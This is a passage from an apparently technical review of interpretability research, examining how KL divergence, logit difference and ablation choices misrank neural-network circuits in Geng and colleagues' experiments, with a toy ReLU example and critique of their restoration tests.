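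On InterpBench, KL divergence does much better than logit difference, except under zero ablation. Many of logit difference's failures are trivial. On one task, logit difference misranked all 30 of EAP-IG's circuits against the planted circuit under every ablation. In the earlier version, EAP-IG's circuits for that task had an average $Q$ of 100%, compared with 99.93% for the planted circuit.

KL divergence's low misranking rates on InterpBench should also be read with caution. A pair with equal $Q$ can't count as misranked, and 38% of the InterpBench comparisons were ties, against 15% for language models. Without ties, KL divergence misranked about 27% of comparisons on InterpBench and 34% in language models, a much smaller difference than between the raw rates of 17% and 29%. The EAP circuits are also odd, because the paper says attribution on InterpBench used KL divergence as its objective,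 which should make plain EAP score every edge zero.

### Thirty out of thirty

The clearest reversals come from comparing one algorithm's circuits with the published circuit. The table gives the number of misranked pairs out of 30.

| Algorithm and task | Measure | Resample | Mean | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC, Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| ACDC, Greater-Than | Logit difference | 30 | 30 | 0 |
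| ACDC, Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP, IOI | KL divergence | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| EAP, IOI | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| EAP, IOI | Probability difference | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| ACDC, IOI | KL divergence | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| ACDC, IOI | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| ACDC, IOI | Probability difference | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| EAP-IG, IOI | KL divergence | 23 | 23 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, IOI | Logit difference | 4 | 4 | 23 |
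| EAP-IG, IOI | Probability difference | 4 | 4 | 23 |

For ACDC on Greater-Than, KL divergence ranks all 30 pairs correctly with resampling and all 30 wrongly with zeros. Logit difference gives the opposite results. If the published circuit is treated as the output of a rival method, careful work by hand, then changing only the replacement value or only the measure reverses the ranking of the two methods in all 30 pairs.

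The gap in $Q$ behind this result may be small. The paper lists it for only one of the 30 pairs, where it is one percentage point. The published circuit's $Q$ was 99.7% in the earlier version, so no circuit could beat it by a full point, and ACDC's circuit must be the slightly worse one in that pair. KL divergence with resampling therefore correctly ranks the published circuit higher, while logit difference ranks ACDC's higher.

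Greater-Than has many valid answers, which probably affects logit difference. If the start year ends in 32, there are 67 valid endings, and all count equally in the average, even those to which the model gives very low probability. A circuit can improve its score by raising the logits of these unlikely endings without making a valid answer any more likely to come first. Probability difference gives unlikely endings almost no weight, and it ranked all 30 ACDC circuits correctly under every ablation.

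The pattern is different on IOI, where KL divergence and logit difference both rank EAP's circuits correctly against the published one under resample ablation. Under mean ablation, KL divergence misranks 29 of 30 pairs and logit difference misranks none. Under zero ablation, logit difference misranks all 30 and KL divergence misranks none. ACDC's IOI circuits give almost the same results. Neither measure works with all three ablation types, so adopting one of them everywhere would not fix the problem.

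These counts are weaker evidence than they look. A result of 30 out of 30 is closer to one observation than to thirty independent ones, because all 30 pairs share the same published circuit and the same prompts, and circuits from repeated runs of one algorithm tend to resemble each other. In the EAP-IG rows, each measure is wrong on either 23 or 4 pairs, which add up to 27. The simplest explanation is that three pairs are tied on $Q$ and each score ranks the same side higher in the other 27, so a change of score that reverses one of these rankings reverses them all.

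Geng and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment without any discovery algorithm, which gives more varied circuits. They started from each reference circuit and swapped some of its components for random ones from outside it, keeping the size the same. The swaps ranged from a single component to 75% of the circuit. For IOI and Greater-Than, this gave 180 edited circuits each, and so 16,110 pairs. With zero ablation, the misranking rates were:

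| Task | KL divergence | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 19.5% | 78.7% |
| Greater-Than | 53.4% | 24.6% |

As with the discovered circuits, KL divergence is the better measure on IOI and logit difference is better on Greater-Than. On IOI, someone using logit difference with zero ablation would do far better by choosing the circuit with the lower score.

KL divergence with zeros can misrank two circuits even when one is much worse than the other. On Greater-Than, it misranked the published circuit and an edited one in 26 of 30 cases when half of the edges were random. In the earlier version, circuits with this much damage had an average $Q$ of 55%, compared with 99.7% for the published circuit. On IOI with means, KL divergence misranked the two circuits in 25 of 30 cases when the edits affected 5% of the edges, and in none when they affected half.

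### Unfamiliar inputs

Geng and colleagues suggest that the misrankings come from "context distortion", in which ablation changes the inputs to the components a circuit keeps, and therefore what those components compute. The same kind of replacement can affect two circuits differently. For example, one may score better because replacing activations with zeros disrupts it less, not because it contains more of the mechanism.

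A single component with three inputs shows how this can reverse an order. Suppose its output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c + s + w - 3)$$

where $c$ is 3 on every prompt, $s$ is a strong signal and $w$ a weak one. On the clean prompt $s = 2$ and $w = 0.5$, and on the corrupted prompt $s = -2$ and $w = -0.5$. The full model's output on the clean prompt is 2.5.

| Circuit | Output with resampling | Output with zeros |
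| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps $s$ and $w$ | 2.5 | 0 |
| Keeps $c$ and $w$ | 0 | 0.5 |

Resampling leaves the constant in place, so the circuit with both signals matches the model perfectly. Zero ablation removes the constant, so that circuit's total input falls below zero and the ReLU outputs zero. The circuit that lacks the strong signal then scores slightly better. The positional edge in the tracr models caused problems for a similar reason.

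To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits, half of them from language models. KL divergence had to prefer the worse circuit on both the validation and the held-out prompts, and the gap in $Q$ had to be at least half a point. They then gave some of the excluded connections their original signals back:

1. Group the excluded connections by the component that receives them.
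2. Pick about 80% of the groups at random. On those connections, replace the ablated signals with the values they carry in the full model on the same prompt.
3. Check whether KL divergence on the validation prompts now prefers the circuit with the higher original $Q$. Do this for ten random choices.
4. Repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, choosing from within the first subset that worked. If none worked, choose from all the groups again.
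5. Test every successful subset on the held-out prompts.

In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one subset corrected the order on both sets of prompts. Larger subsets worked more often, correcting 92 pairs at the 80% level and 60 at the 5% level. A typical correction at the 5% level restored 17 connections into a single component, so the wrong order sometimes depends on a very small part of the ablation.

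The total of 96 is less impressive because each pair got up to 50 attempts and needed only one success. If a random subset had only a 6% chance of correcting the order on both sets of prompts, 50 independent attempts would repair about 95% of pairs. The real attempts were not independent, since smaller subsets often came from larger successful ones. The 92 repairs at the 80% level, from ten attempts each, are harder to explain by luck. But a circuit with most of its missing signals restored is close to the full model, so both circuits have a low KL divergence and a small change can reverse their order.

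The choice of pairs is also a problem, because all 100 started in the wrong order and any shuffling of the scores could only improve the ranking. Geng and colleagues didn't try the same restorations on pairs that KL divergence had ranked correctly. If restoring signals put many of those in the wrong order, the repairs would be weak evidence about context distortion.

Restoring a signal makes the inputs of the retained components more familiar, as the explanation requires, but it also gives the circuit information about the prompt that it would otherwise lack. The better circuit might move ahead because of this information rather than the more familiar inputs. Pairs that used zeros were also no easier to repair than pairs that used resampling, although zeros should produce stranger inputs. Restoration repaired 24 of 25 pairs with zeros and 49 of 50 with resampling, and at the 5% level the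 shares were 56% and 64%.

A matched random control would help separate these explanations. For example, one could change the same number of signals to values from another real prompt. Those values would be typical for the model but carry no information about the current prompt. Geng and colleagues state that they ran no matched random controls and have not shown that their restorations are better than random ones.

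Zhang and colleagues did include such a control in a related experiment on IOI. They added attention heads back to the published circuit at 63 chosen combinations of head and token position. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 points. Matched random additions and shifting the output towards the wrong name both reproduced fewer errors, so the choice of components mattered in this case.
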